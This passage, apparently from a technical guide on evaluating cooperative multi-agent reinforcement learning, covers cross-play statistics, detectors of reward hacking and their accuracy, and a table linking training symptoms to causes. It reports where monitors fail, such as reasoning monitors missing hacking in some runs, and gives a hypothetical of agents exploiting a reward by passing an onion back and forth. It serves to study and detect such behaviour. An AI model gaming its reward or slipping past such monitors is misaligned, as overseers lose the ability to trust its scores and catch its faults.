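Eight runs give 28 pairings in that table, but treating these as 28 independent results would be a statistical mistake, because each run appears in seven of them. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore use each run in only one pairing when they calculate intervals. They also warn that a few weak runs can dominate the full table. For example, three weak runs out of eight take part in 18 of the 28 pairings. Pairing each run only once, at random, would include the same share of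 weak runs on average, though, so the remedy is to train more seeds.

Wolski and colleagues also tested whether different seeds are a fair substitute for teams built by different engineers. They trained 22 versions of one algorithm with different network designs and settings, discarded the 11 that did badly in self-play, and paired agents from the other 11. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so seeds were a good substitute in this test, which covered only one game and one algorithm.

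### Detectors of proxy gaming

Automatic detectors can search far more games than people can watch. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors that look for signs such as unusual action sequences or a growing gap between the training reward and the true objective. Experts had labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

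In 1,000 such episodes, the detectors would catch 174 of 213 cases and raise 48 false alarms. If only 2% of episodes contained hacking and the detectors were equally accurate, they would catch 16 cases and raise about 60 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. Some of the detectors also need the true objective as an input, which designers who rely on human judgement usually don't have. Designers who do have it can compare checkpoints directly.

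Language models can look for reward hacking without a true score. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on about 5,000 examples from existing datasets. Of the models tested on every example, the two best were right about 93% of the time and raised false alarms on 2.2% and 3.5% of clean examples. The weakest model raised false alarms on 35%. The four best models tested on every example were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of tool use, which are the examples most like the work of a team of agents.

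Detectors recognise supplied examples of reward hacking more easily than they catch a model that is still learning. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that two detectors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses after training, but cautions that this doesn't measure how well they detect the trained models' own new responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether detectors could find when hacking began in six training runs. Two fixed monitors that read the model's reasoning raised no alarm in three of the runs, and giving them the training score did not make them more accurate in the others.

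All these detectors were built for single agents, but a team can exploit a reward through actions that look normal when each agent is examined separately. If a reward model rewards picking up onions, two cooks could pass one onion back and forth across a counter all game. A detector for teams should therefore examine the agents' joint actions. Its alarms are a good way to choose games for judges to watch, but a random sample of games is also needed to estimate how common the problem is.

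### From symptom to cause

The same symptom can have several causes. After a reward refresh, for example, the learned return may drop because the scale has changed, because the new model has stopped rewarding an exploit, or because the agents have become worse. Scoring the same recorded games with the old and new reward models shows whether the drop comes from the reward model or the agents, since the behaviour in those games can't have changed.

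| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned return rises, true return stays flat or falls | The agents exploit errors in the reward model | Have judges compare checkpoints; retrain one agent under each reward |
| Learned and true return are both flat, and below what other runs reach | The team is stuck at a poor equilibrium, or the algorithm has failed | Retrain one agent under the true reward, then two together |
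| Learned return drops after a reward refresh | A change of scale, a corrected error, or outdated value estimates | Score old games with both models; compare the true return before and after further training |
| High self-play, low cross-play | Separate runs learned different conventions | Inspect the full table of pairings; train with varied partners and test again |
| High cross-play, but people dislike the agents | The runs share a reward error, or the score omits something people value | Have people play with the agents and compare their ratings with the score |
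| One agent is idle | The others can do its work, or it has no incentive to contribute | Remove it, retrain the others and measure the true return |
| A few runs are much worse than the rest | Unlucky starting points or unstable training | Train more seeds and show each run separately |
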